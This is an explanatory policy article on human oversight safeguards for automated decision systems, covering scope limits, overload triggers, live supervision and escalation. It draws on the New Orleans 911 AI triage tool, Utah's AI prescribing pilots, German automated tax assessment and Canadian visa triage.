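# Human safeguards for automated decision systems: limited scope, activation under overload, live supervision and escalation

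## The four safeguards and a 911 centre that uses some of them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, a decision about a person or a case, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit or whether an emergency caller speaks to a person straight away. Some systems use machine learning and others apply fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both kinds. It is a survey by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

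Organisations that hand decisions to software usually keep people involved. With a human in the loop, a person must act before a decision takes effect, as when a caseworker signs each refusal. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A weaker arrangement has nobody watching, and someone reviews the records later. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop an output before it does any harm. A later audit may improve the software, but it comes too late to prevent harm in the cases it reviews.

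These labels describe a person's position in the process but little of what the person does. A caseworker who approves whatever appears on the screen is nominally in the loop, but the decision is automated in practice (the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this). The usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A very low override rate, meaning that reviewers change hardly any of the system's outputs, is a rough sign of this bias, but a very accurate system would also produce a low rate. Lawyers test for meaningful human involvement, which means that a person really took part in the decision rather than only approving it.

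### What each safeguard is for

Scope limits, overload triggers, live supervision and escalation are four common safeguards in organisations that want more than a nominal human presence. They guard against different errors, so one cannot replace another.

A scope limit is a rule that sets which cases or outcomes the system may handle. It keeps the software away from cases it wasn't built or tested for. For example, a benefits office might let its software approve claims but never refuse them. The software must enforce this rule, because systems do not reliably stay within the conditions their designers had in mind. The EDPS gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla with Autopilot on failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The scene was rare in the driving software's training data, but the software kept operating.

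An overload trigger turns the system on only when all staff are busy or a queue passes a set level. It keeps people from having to go through a machine to get help when an employee is free to take the case, but it doesn't make the machine's answers more accurate. It also lowers the standard the machine has to meet, because the machine is compared with waiting on hold instead of with a trained employee's judgement.

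Under live supervision, a person follows the system's cases as they happen and can take over or stop it. This is the safeguard for errors the software does not flag, including errors in cases well within its scope. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the supervisor needs a means of overriding the system, such as a stop button, enough information to judge its decisions, the authority to go against it, and intentions that fit the job.

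Escalation passes a case from the system to a person. It is meant for cases that fall within the scope but turn out to be unclear, such as a benefit claim where the income records contradict what the claimant declared. The rule is often an escalation threshold, the level of estimated error risk above which a case goes to a person. The threshold is only as good as the system's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. If the software is confident when it is wrong, it does not escalate its mistakes. The EDPS points to Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British GP service, which had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, according to the health regulator's 2018 report. A very cautious threshold escalates too many cases, and each one adds to the backlog, the cases waiting for a person at a given moment.

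### One call, step by step

New Orleans has run a small and unusually well-described example since autumn 2023. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which answers the city's 911 emergency calls and 311 non-emergency calls, struggled with duplicate calls. Karl Fasold, the district's executive director, told a radio interviewer that each car crash brings in 20 or more calls, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Those calls join the same queue as all the others. In GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, Alex Dizengof, chief technology officer of Carbyne, which supplies the district's call software, said that a caller with a heart attack goes to the back of the queue because nobody can tell what a call is about until someone answers it.

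Carbyne's answer was a triage tool that sorts calls before a person hears them. The sequence below follows the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), with a few details from GovTech and Fox News.

1. Someone reports a crash and the district notifies responders. The crash now has a location in the computer-aided dispatch system, which Carbyne's software can read.
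2. Another 911 call comes in while every call-taker is busy.
3. The software checks where the call is coming from. If the caller is within 200 metres of the known crash, the AI answers. A caller anywhere else waits for a person as usual.
4. The AI voice says that the caller has reached New Orleans 911 and asks one question: is the call about the accident at this location?
5. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. So does speech that the system cannot make out.
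6. After a "yes", the voice tells the caller that 911 knows about the accident. Anyone who is involved or has more information should stay on the line for a person. Everyone else may hang up.

The tool cannot dispatch responders, rank a call's urgency or end a call, the district told Fox News, and it is not a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. The district trained it on local 911 recordings to handle New Orleans accents and street names. Each call still leaves a log entry and an audio recording, in case detectives want to find a witness later. Callers are not told that they are talking to an AI, though GovTech describes the voice as obviously not human.

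In effect, the tool decides that a call is a duplicate and doesn't need a person. The caller is the one who hangs up, but does so because of what the voice has just said, and no employee is involved at that point. Staff normally have to try to call back anyone who leaves the 911 queue before reaching a person. Fasold explained on the radio that a caller who has said "yes" to the AI no longer counts as an abandoned call, so staff don't have to call back, which the caller probably doesn't know.

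The 200-metre rule and the restriction to crashes are scope limits, and the all-busy rule is an overload trigger. The return to the queue is an unusual form of escalation because it usually depends on the caller's answer rather than the machine's estimate of its own error risk. The exception is when the software cannot understand the caller's speech. This method is simple and robust, since a frightened or confused caller is unlikely to answer a question about somebody else's accident with a clear "yes", and it almost entirely avoids the calibration problem. Its weakness is that it does not catch a caller who says "yes" in good faith but is mistaken.

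Two of the safeguards, activation under overload and escalation, also fit together awkwardly. The tool runs when every call-taker is busy, so escalation puts a caller in a queue for people who were all on the phone a moment earlier. It is unclear from the district's explainer whether the caller keeps the place they would have had without the AI's question.

### Does it wait until everyone is busy?

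The busy rule may not always apply, despite the district's statements. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold said in August 2026 that the tool runs only when all call-takers are busy with other callers. He gave the same condition in his radio interview, and Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) repeats it from the district's explainer. But GovTech's article, a Times-Picayune story from earlier in 2026 for which Fasold and Dizengof both gave interviews, reports that anyone calling from within 200 metres of a live crash goes "immediately" to the AI, and doesn't mention any condition about busy staff.

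The original plan was different again. The launch announcement by the Orleans Parish Communication District (2023) described a system that begins to triage when it detects a spike in call volume. All call-takers can be busy without a spike, for example when a few unrelated calls come in during a thinly staffed night shift, while a well-staffed afternoon shift can handle a spike and still have call-takers free. How often all call-takers are busy depends on call volume, call length and the number of people on shift.

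The district's current account is probably right for 2026, because it is specific and the people who run the tool have given it repeatedly. But every account that includes the busy rule traces back to the district, and none includes a log showing how many call-takers were free when the AI picked up.

The difference matters most to a caller near a crash who is reporting an unrelated emergency. If all call-takers are busy, that caller would have been waiting anyway, so the AI's question adds little or no delay. But if a call-taker is free, the caller loses a few seconds talking to a machine about the crash.

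A mistaken news story from the summer of 2026 shows how much the design depends on these entry conditions. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026) left out both the busy rule and the 200-metre rule, and national outlets picked it up. It described the conversation roughly correctly, including the question about the incident and the transfer to a person after a "no", but without the two rules, callers all over the city would have that conversation. The corrected version, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), adds both rules in the district's own wording.

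### How much work it saves

The most-quoted numbers come from the vendor, Carbyne. Its *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports that the tool triaged more than 3,500 events over 90 days and cut redundant calls by over 30% "among triaged calls". Carbyne says the tool can be expected to handle six of the 20 calls that a crash might bring, saving up to 16 minutes of staff time. It also says distressed callers got an answer "up to 40 seconds quicker on average", which mixes a maximum with a mean and gives no comparison period.

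Orleans Parish Communication District's *2025 Budget Proposal* (2024) lists between 35,000 and 40,000 emergency calls in each full month from March to September 2024, or about 1,245 a day. If an "event" is one call, then 3,500 events in 90 days is 39 a day, about 3% of the total. The 30% reduction applies only to those events, so it would be around 1% of all 911 calls.

The director's estimates of the staff time saved are hard to reconcile. An early one was two full-time posts, which at 40 hours a week each is 80 hours a week, or more than 11 hours a day. By 2026 Fasold was telling the Times-Picayune that the district gets back at least "two hours a day of call taker time", about a third of one post. Part of the gap may come from how one reads Carbyne's "events". The case study implies that each call a person does not have to take saves up to 2.7 minutes of staff time (16 minutes for six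 calls), and at that rate the possible readings give very different savings.

| Reading of "3,500 events in 90 days" | Calls a day that no person takes | Staff time saved a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An event is a call, and 30% of them end without a person | 12 | about half an hour |
| An event is a call, and all of them end without a person | 39 | about 1¾ hours |
| An event is a crash, and each sheds six calls | 233 | about 10½ hours |

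The last row comes close to two full-time posts, but it is very unlikely to be right. The AI would have to handle nearly a fifth of all 911 calls on its own, while Fasold said on the radio that callers reach a human "90 percent of the time". At 20 calls per crash, about 780 of the city's 1,245 daily calls would also have to be about crashes. The middle row is close to the later estimate of two hours a day, and it fits Fasold's remark that most people who say "yes" then thank the AI and hang up. It does not fit a reduction of only 30%, unless that figure refers to something else, such as the share of each crash's calls that arrive while everyone is busy. Two hours a day seems the safer figure to use, though it is still an estimate from the agency that chose the tool.

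Answer times don't settle the matter either. The American standard is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. The tool was already in use when the district's share fell from 84% in March 2024 to 75% in April and May, then rose to 93% in August. The budget proposal also shows that the district hired 19 operations staff in March and April, some of whom would have finished training by late summer. A year later, when the share was 85% to 90%, Fasold credited additional call-takers, according to Orleans Parish Communication District's *Regular Board Meeting* (2025). Staffing changes of that size could easily hide an effect of two hours a day.

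The centre adopted the tool because it was short of staff. Fasold told Carbyne that roughly a third of his intake positions were unfilled, and in the 2026 Times-Picayune story he estimates that the agency is about 40% short of full staffing. However, the September 2025 board minutes record only 13 vacancies in operations, against 145 budgeted posts a year earlier. Perhaps the 40% estimate is based on the staff the district thinks it needs, while the minutes list only unfilled posts that the city has agreed to pay for.

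### A wider circle

The tool's scope has grown. *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI* (Wood, 2024) described the district as still testing it in July 2024, although the district dates its live operation to the previous autumn. The early version worked within 100 metres of a crash and could handle only one incident at a time. The radius is now 200 metres, and Fasold told the Times-Picayune that the AI agents have the location of every live crash in the city.

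Doubling the radius from 100 to 200 metres quadruples the circle's area, from about 3 hectares to nearly 13. If unrelated emergencies are spread evenly over a neighbourhood, four times as many of them will now fall inside the zone where the AI may answer calls. Dropping the limit of one incident can enlarge the zone further. Five simultaneous crashes whose circles do not overlap would put about 63 hectares under the rule, twenty times what the early version could cover.

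The larger circle helps the tool catch many duplicates that a tighter one would miss, because a driver who passes a wreck at 50 kilometres an hour is 100 metres beyond it in about seven seconds, with hardly enough time to pick up a phone. It also makes the tool more likely to treat two incidents as one, which Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former helicopter paramedic, considers the biggest risk in the system. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), he recalls a crew treating a critically injured person when a call came in from a nearby spot about a similar injury. The human dispatchers first took it for the same incident. Then someone wondered why anyone would be calling 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead, and it turned out to be a different crash.

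Suppose that second crash happened in New Orleans at a busy moment, 150 metres from the first. A passing driver calls 911, is asked about an accident at a nearby junction, says "yes", learns that 911 knows about it, and hangs up. The next driver may well do the same. People who are hurt will probably stay on the line, since the voice tells anyone involved to do so. The voice also names the location, so an attentive caller has a chance to object. Someone who doesn't know the street names, or who can see only one wreck, is less likely to notice the mistake.

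So far the district has used the tool only for car crashes. It told Fox News that it has looked at other clusters of calls in a test environment and will not add a category unless it can ensure that the tool works properly. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, warned Northeastern Global News about this kind of "mission creep". Her example was an AI that ends up handling 911 calls entirely, which would be a much bigger change than a larger circle on a map. But a promise about categories would not have prevented the circle from growing, because it grew without any change of category.

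The district is more relaxed about 311, where it is preparing an AI agent to answer requests for information, which make up about half of all calls to that line. The agent will not be able to open service requests. Fasold told Axios that on the non-emergency side, "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". A mistake on a 911 call could kill someone. That difference is a sensible basis for a scope limit, provided that the software can identify which kind of call it has answered.

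### The Bourbon Street calls

An attack began at Bourbon and Canal Streets at about 3:15 a.m. on 1 January 2025, according to NOLA Ready (2025), the city's emergency information site. A man drove a pickup truck into the holiday crowd. The AI answered the first two 911 calls about the attack before routing them to a person, Fasold told the Times-Picayune, and the incident was classified as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds.

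This seems inconsistent with the published design. The tool is supposed to answer only after someone has reported a crash and responders know about it, so the first calls about a new event should never reach it. An unrelated crash within 200 metres may already have been on the system, which is plausible on New Year's Eve. A police officer on the street may also have radioed in a vehicle striking pedestrians, so that the dispatch system already listed a "hit-and-run" when the first members of the public got through. Another possibility is that the entry conditions were looser in practice than the published design specified. The GovTech article does not say which explanation is correct, or who applied the label.

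On any of these readings, the scope limit failed to keep a mass-casualty attack away from the AI. The rule selects calls by location and by the type of incident already on file, so it does not distinguish a truck driven into a crowd from a traffic accident. Fasold has said that the AI will never be used for real emergency calls, but the software cannot identify a real emergency until after it has answered the call. The next safeguard protected these callers, since both calls went on to a person. None of the accounts connects the 20 seconds with a delay in sending help, and it would be wrong to assume one.

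### Who checks the AI's calls

All public information about the tool's accuracy comes from the district or Carbyne. The district told Fox News that it tested the tool for several months before live use, and that staff then reviewed every call the AI handled in the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. The district's compliance team has continued auditing since.

Reviewing every call is much more than many organisations do, but finding no errors doesn't mean the error rate is zero. Carbyne's figure for 90 days is about 3,500 calls. If the review covered that many (the two periods may not be the same), the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 3,500, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 39 calls a day, that would be about a dozen errors a year. The review also took place before the Bourbon Street attack and, if it began with live use in autumn 2023,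 before or around the time the radius grew.

A reviewer cannot tell a mistaken "yes" from a correct one by listening alone, because in both recordings the caller agrees that the call is about the known accident and hangs up. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to look for a separate incident nearby that came to light later, and the district has not described its audit in enough detail to show whether anyone does this. According to the September 2025 board minutes, the compliance team checks human call-takers by listening to randomly selected calls and calls about major incidents, and comparing them with the protocol. That method suits a long conversation with many steps to get wrong better than an exchange with a single question.

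All of this checking happens after the call. The district's explainer, Fasold's statement and the answers given to Fox News mention recordings, audits and the automatic return to the queue, but none describes a person who follows the AI's calls as they happen. *Emergency Call Triage*, the product page of the vendor Carbyne, does not describe one either. It presents the tool as a way for even an understaffed centre to get through a major crisis. On the published evidence, New Orleans uses a scope limit, an overload trigger (if the district's version is right) and a form of escalation, but no live supervision.

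That may be a reasonable choice for a tool that asks one question. To help a mistaken caller, a supervisor would have to step in during the few seconds between "yes" and the end of the call, and would need to know something about the street that the caller did not. The district had filled nine of its 16 operations supervisor posts when it drew up its 2025 budget request, and one of those supervisors may well be able to see which calls the AI has taken. If so, that supervisor would be watching while every call-taker is already on a call.

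## Limiting what the system may decide

The 200-metre circle in New Orleans limits the system's scope by location. Other organisations limit their software by the type of case, by the outcomes it can reach, or by how long it has been in service. Any such rule needs three parts: the cases that may enter, the cases or outcomes it blocks, and a default for cases that nobody foresaw. The default is easy to overlook, but it determines whether a person or the machine handles an unforeseen case.

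### Four kinds of limit

| Limit by | What enters | What the rule blocks | Default when a case does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Cases on a list, such as mild acne in adults | Everything off the list | A person takes the case |
| Place or time | Calls from near a known crash while all staff are busy | Calls from elsewhere or at quieter times | The ordinary queue |
| Direction of outcome | Any application, but the software may only approve | Automatic refusals | A person decides |
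| Stage | The same cases throughout | Unchecked decisions, until the system has passed a test | The stricter level of checking continues |

Real designs usually combine several of these. A limit by type can list the cases the software may handle, so that anything unlisted goes to a person, or it can list only the exceptions, so that anything unlisted stays with the software. Utah wrote a list of permitted cases for its prescribing software, while German tax law comes closer to a list of exceptions.

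### Utah's acne prescriptions

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health used such an agreement to begin offering first-time acne prescriptions through an app, without an office visit.

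The software works from facial images and structured clinical data. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that it can only choose among preapproved treatments (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The permitted drugs are low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Oral drugs, including isotretinoin (Accutane), are excluded. The software also has "hard stops", fixed rules that block or escalate a patient whatever treatment the model would have picked. They cover anyone under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drug.

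The list of drugs is a more reliable safeguard than the hard stops, which work only if the software knows that the patient is pregnant or has severe acne. If the software misjudges the patient, the list ensures that the worst it can do is issue the wrong cream. That can still be harmful (doctors generally avoid tretinoin in pregnancy), but it is much better than issuing the wrong pill.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules "solely as outlined in the Proposal", meaning the company's own plan and safety protocol, which form part of the contract. This excludes unforeseen cases by default. Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the product is a medical device that needs federal review.

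The pilot also loosens human checking in stages, and the two public accounts of those stages don't match.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The software prescribes and a physician reviews the decisions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the fact |
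| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% every month, plus every adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The state's version may be a general template for pilots of this kind, in which case the protocol attached to Nolla's contract would take precedence. The two accounts differ more on what ends a stage. ASCO AI in Oncology gives only patient numbers, while the state's FAQ requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the software, with no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", before a company can apply to move on, and a company that misses a benchmark remains at its current stage.

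A performance test is better than a head count, but 100 patients would provide weak evidence. If physicians would agree with 92% of the software's choices in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of scoring 95% or more over 100 prescriptions. The hard stops are more difficult to test, because only patients who ought to be stopped provide evidence. If ten of the first 100 patients fall into an excluded group, software that misses a quarter of such patients would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, which is only just above the state's threshold.

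Who does the checking also matters. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is on the physician team that oversees the pilot. The state says that outside auditors and academic groups will examine decision logs and stress-test the guardrails, which should help. After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, the state's rules also require the company to report within 24 hours and physicians to go back to approving every prescription.

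### The earlier renewals pilot

Nolla's pilot came after a narrower one by Doctronic, another health technology company, which began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software can only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It must pass a case to a physician if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

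Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they would check only random samples.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that a refill is itself a clinical decision that requires checking doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that check "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". State officials refused, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That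 was a good answer for April, but it doesn't address the later phases, in which the software would send renewals to the pharmacy by itself.

Five months of results came out in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages. Here they are as counts per 1,000 requests.

| What the software did | What the reviewing physician thought | Requests per 1,000 |
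|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as lab results | 65 |
| Escalated to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated to a physician | Found the escalation overcautious | 87 |

The 65 matter most for the scope limit. In the first phase, a physician caught them before they reached a pharmacy. In a later phase, they would go through unless a pharmacist objected, and a physician might see some of them afterwards.

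The state also has a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that satisfied at least one of two physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information but, on this account, did not recheck any approvals, some of which might also have failed a second review. The second review could therefore only raise the figure. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

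None of this is evidence of harm. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months and no disagreements between the software and clinicians rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

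The state has also tightened the requirements for moving from the first phase to the second. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, many easy blood pressure renewals could have qualified the software to renew antidepressants, which physicians had hardly seen it handle. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate found in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

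### German tax returns: automatic unless something pulls them out

German law, by contrast, has let tax offices assess returns entirely by computer since 2017, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the software uses the taxpayer's entries and data the tax office already holds. It may decide for or against the taxpayer, so the bill can be higher than expected. The taxpayer then has a month to object.

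Several things can pull a return out of the automatic process. Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use risk management software, which flags returns that need a closer look, on four conditions:

- Officials must examine whatever the software flags.
- Random selection must send a sufficient number of cases to officials for a full check.
- Officials must be able to choose cases for a full check themselves.
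- Tax authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its aims.

The return also includes a field for anything that taxpayers think an official should look at, and under section 155(4) an entry there counts as a reason for human handling. This is a simple and rather clever safeguard, since people with unusual cases often know they are unusual long before any software could detect it. It doesn't help people who never notice the field or don't know that their case is unusual.

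The random checks let officials estimate how many errors the software misses. Flagged returns can't provide that estimate, because they show only how often the software is right when it flags a return. Suppose that 10,000 returns pass without a flag, and officials pick 200 of them at random and find serious errors in six. That suggests an error rate of about 3%, or 300 bad assessments among the 10,000, though with a sample this small, the real number could be anywhere from about 110 to 640.

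The statute doesn't define a "sufficient number". It also forbids publication of the system's details where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, because people who knew that deductions below a certain amount escape scrutiny would claim just under that amount. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the limit. Section 88(5) doesn't even require tax offices to publish the error rate from their random checks, which would reveal little about how the system works.

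### Canada's visa triage: the software may only say yes

Canada's immigration department limits which outcomes its software may decide. A visitor visa application raises two questions, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility depends mostly on whether the applicant is a genuine visitor who can pay for the trip and will leave on time. Admissibility covers matters such as criminal records and security.

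The software sorts applications using rules that the department derived from officers' past decisions and expertise. If an application looks routine, the software may find the applicant eligible, and an officer then decides on admissibility and makes the final decision. Every other application goes to an officer who considers both eligibility and admissibility. The software cannot refuse anyone and does not recommend refusals.

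A person decides by default, as in Utah, but the rule doesn't need a list of permitted cases. Anyone may apply, and any application the software doesn't recognise as routine goes through the same process as every application did before. If the software wrongly finds someone eligible, an officer still handles the file but no longer checks eligibility.

### Insurers may not refuse by algorithm

Several American states have written a similar asymmetry into law for health insurance. Insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, and some use software to do it. A California law in force since January 2025 bars such software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that judgement to a licensed physician or another qualified health professional. A 2025 Texas law forbids using automated systems to make an adverse decision "wholly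 or partly". Arizona's law, also from 2025, requires a medical director to personally review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds, and the director may not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation.

These laws leave insurers free to approve treatment automatically. This makes sense because a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, which is more serious than the insurer losing some money on a wrong approval. The case for automatic approval is less clear for visitor visas, but applicants have little reason to object to being approved quickly.

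With prescription renewals, by contrast, approval is the dangerous decision, since the patient may have developed a side effect or started taking something that interacts with the drug. Like Canada's system, Doctronic's design lets software approve the easy cases and sends the rest to a person, but those approvals are what the medical board was worried about. An approve-only rule protects people only where a wrong approval does less harm than a wrong refusal. Elsewhere, the system has to be limited to certain types of case, or a person has to check its decisions before they take effect.

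### Misjudging what is in scope

All of these rules depend on correctly judging whether the system may handle a case. Often the software itself makes that judgement, and it can be wrong, as with the Bourbon Street calls that reached the New Orleans AI as a hit-and-run.

Some of Utah's tests are easy for a computer, such as checking whether a drug is on the list. Others need judgement. Nolla's software must stop when acne scores above 3.5 on the Investigator's Global Assessment, a severity scale that usually runs in whole steps from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). Dermatologists can disagree by a step on the same face, and poor lighting in a photo can make scoring harder. If a severe case is scored too low, the patient enters the automated process as a moderate case, and later steps won't necessarily correct the score. For pregnancy, the software probably has to rely on what the patient tells it.

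Renewals involve the same difficulty. The software should renew only prescriptions that are still suitable, but a patient's account may leave out a recent hospital stay or a new diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic's pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Some people may also lie to qualify for automated renewal. Outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks the guardrails make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

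Unnecessary escalations are easier to detect than cases the software should have escalated but decided itself. A person sees each escalated case and can count the unnecessary ones, as Doctronic's physicians did, whereas a case wrongly decided by the software looks like any other routine decision in the record. This is the best argument for random checks like Germany's, since software that escalates based on its own confidence score will keep any case with a high score, even if it should have gone to a person.

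### The slow queue

An approve-only rule can harm people without refusing any of them. Suppose that two groups of visa applicants are equally eligible, but the software quickly approves 60% of one group and only 30% of the other, perhaps because its rules reflect past decisions in which officers approved fewer people from the second group. If a quick approval takes two days and an officer's decision takes 30, the average wait is about 13 days for the first group and nearly 22 for the second. Even if everyone eventually gets a visa, some will get it too late for events such as weddings.

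An officer who knows that the software passes routine files may reasonably infer that it detected something unusual in those left in the slow queue. The officer may then read a file's presence there as a recommendation, even though the software has made none.

How long the slow queue takes depends on what managers do with the time saved. Suppose an office receives 100 files a day, of which 60 are easy and take ten minutes each, and 40 are hard and take 40 minutes each. The staff spend 2,200 minutes a day on them. Software that clears the easy files saves 600 minutes, or 27%. If all the staff stay, the hard files move faster than before. But if managers cut 60% of the staff because 60% of the files are gone, the remaining staff have 880 minutes a day for 1,600 minutes of work, and the backlog grows by 18 hard files a day.

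California's ban on delay by algorithm nominally addresses this problem but is difficult to apply, because the software can approve some requests quickly and leave the rest waiting for a physician without delaying any request itself. A deadline for the physician's decision would probably protect patients better.

When the software turns away a patient in Utah, the slower alternative is the ordinary health system. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that shortages of mental health providers leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care, and it uses that figure to argue for automated renewals. Patients the software turns away face the same shortage, although the acne and renewal pilots reduce the problem by giving them a way to reach a physician at the company.

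### Scopes that widen

Limits on what a system may decide tend to loosen once it is running. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned in her commentary on the Doctronic pilot that after an institution has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it got at the start.

Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its first list for safety, co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, but it hopes to add diabetes medications and GLP-1 drugs (the class that includes Ozempic) once the system has proved safe. How hard that would be depends on the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office's director amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. Nolla's later agreement requires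 all parties to sign any amendment. Neither agreement's amendment clause requires a new evaluation. The office now promises third-party vetting of new proposals, but it doesn't say whether a longer drug list for an existing product would count as one.

The programme as a whole has widened faster than any single pilot, going from renewals to first prescriptions in about nine months. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that in October 2026 Utah had three new pilots that could eventually provide treatment or care plans without human review. Outside clinicians did examine Nolla's proposal first, and by then the medical board had a working group that met with the office. But Doctronic's published results all came from the phase in which a physician approved every renewal, so they show how well software agrees with doctors but can't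 show what happens when the doctors stop checking. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" and argues for common standards that a system would have to meet before practising, much as doctors need a licence.

Canada also widened its system's scope, but with a formal assessment in between. The visa triage began in 2018 with applications from China and India, and in 2022 the department extended it to visitor visa applications from all other countries. It published an algorithmic impact assessment for the larger system. Federal bodies must complete this standard questionnaire before they automate decisions, and the resulting risk rating determines which safeguards apply. The department answers the questions itself, so the assessment is weaker than an outside trial, but it did at least require someone to describe the new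 scope.

A system's scope can also widen without any change to the list of drugs. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have judged many of its escalations overcautious. The state says it is in no hurry, and that its agreements give companies nothing to gain from escalating less. The second claim is hard to believe, because every escalation takes up a physician's time. If tuning removed every escalation that physicians found overcautious, the software would recommend renewal for 807 of every 1,000 requests instead of 720.

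## Turning the system on only when staff are busy

Unlike the scope limits in Utah, Germany and Canada, an overload trigger depends partly on how many people are at work. A manager who leaves a post empty therefore makes the software run more often, without changing the rule or the software.

### What counts as busy

The simplest rule, which the New Orleans district describes, is to turn the system on when every employee is on a call. Even this rule has to specify whether a call-taker who is typing notes after a call counts as being on it, since they aren't talking to anyone but can't answer the next call. In TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the tool works "when human call-takers are unavailable", which could include people who are typing notes or taking a break.

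Another option is to count the callers on hold. Older 911 equipment does this indirectly, by counting phone lines. Under the National Emergency Number Association's definition in *Alternate Routing*, calls can go to another location if all of a centre's 911 trunks (incoming lines) are busy or out of service. A centre with ten lines and six call-takers would have four callers on hold by then.

The same queue length can mean different waits, depending on how many call-takers are working. Suppose calls last three minutes on average and a caller joins behind five others. The expected wait is two minutes with nine call-takers and three minutes with six. A trigger based on expected wait accounts for staffing, though a few unusually long calls can throw the estimate off. Using the time a caller has already waited avoids the need for an estimate, but the system then can't help callers until they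 have waited for the set time.

Offices that handle paperwork can turn the system on when the backlog reaches a set size. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 claims a day, its staff can decide 95, and software starts taking claims when 500 are waiting. In the long run, the software will decide the other five claims a day on average. Raising the trigger to 1,000 claims postpones the start and makes claimants wait longer, but it doesn't reduce the software's long-run share of the work.

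A manager can also switch the system on by hand for a particular event. April Heinze, a vice president at NENA, gives an example in the Independent Tribune's *Artificial intelligence allows 911 operators to dispatch help faster*. During a wildfire or a major crash, a centre could temporarily have a computer answer all 911 calls from the area and ask callers whether they are reporting that event or a different emergency.

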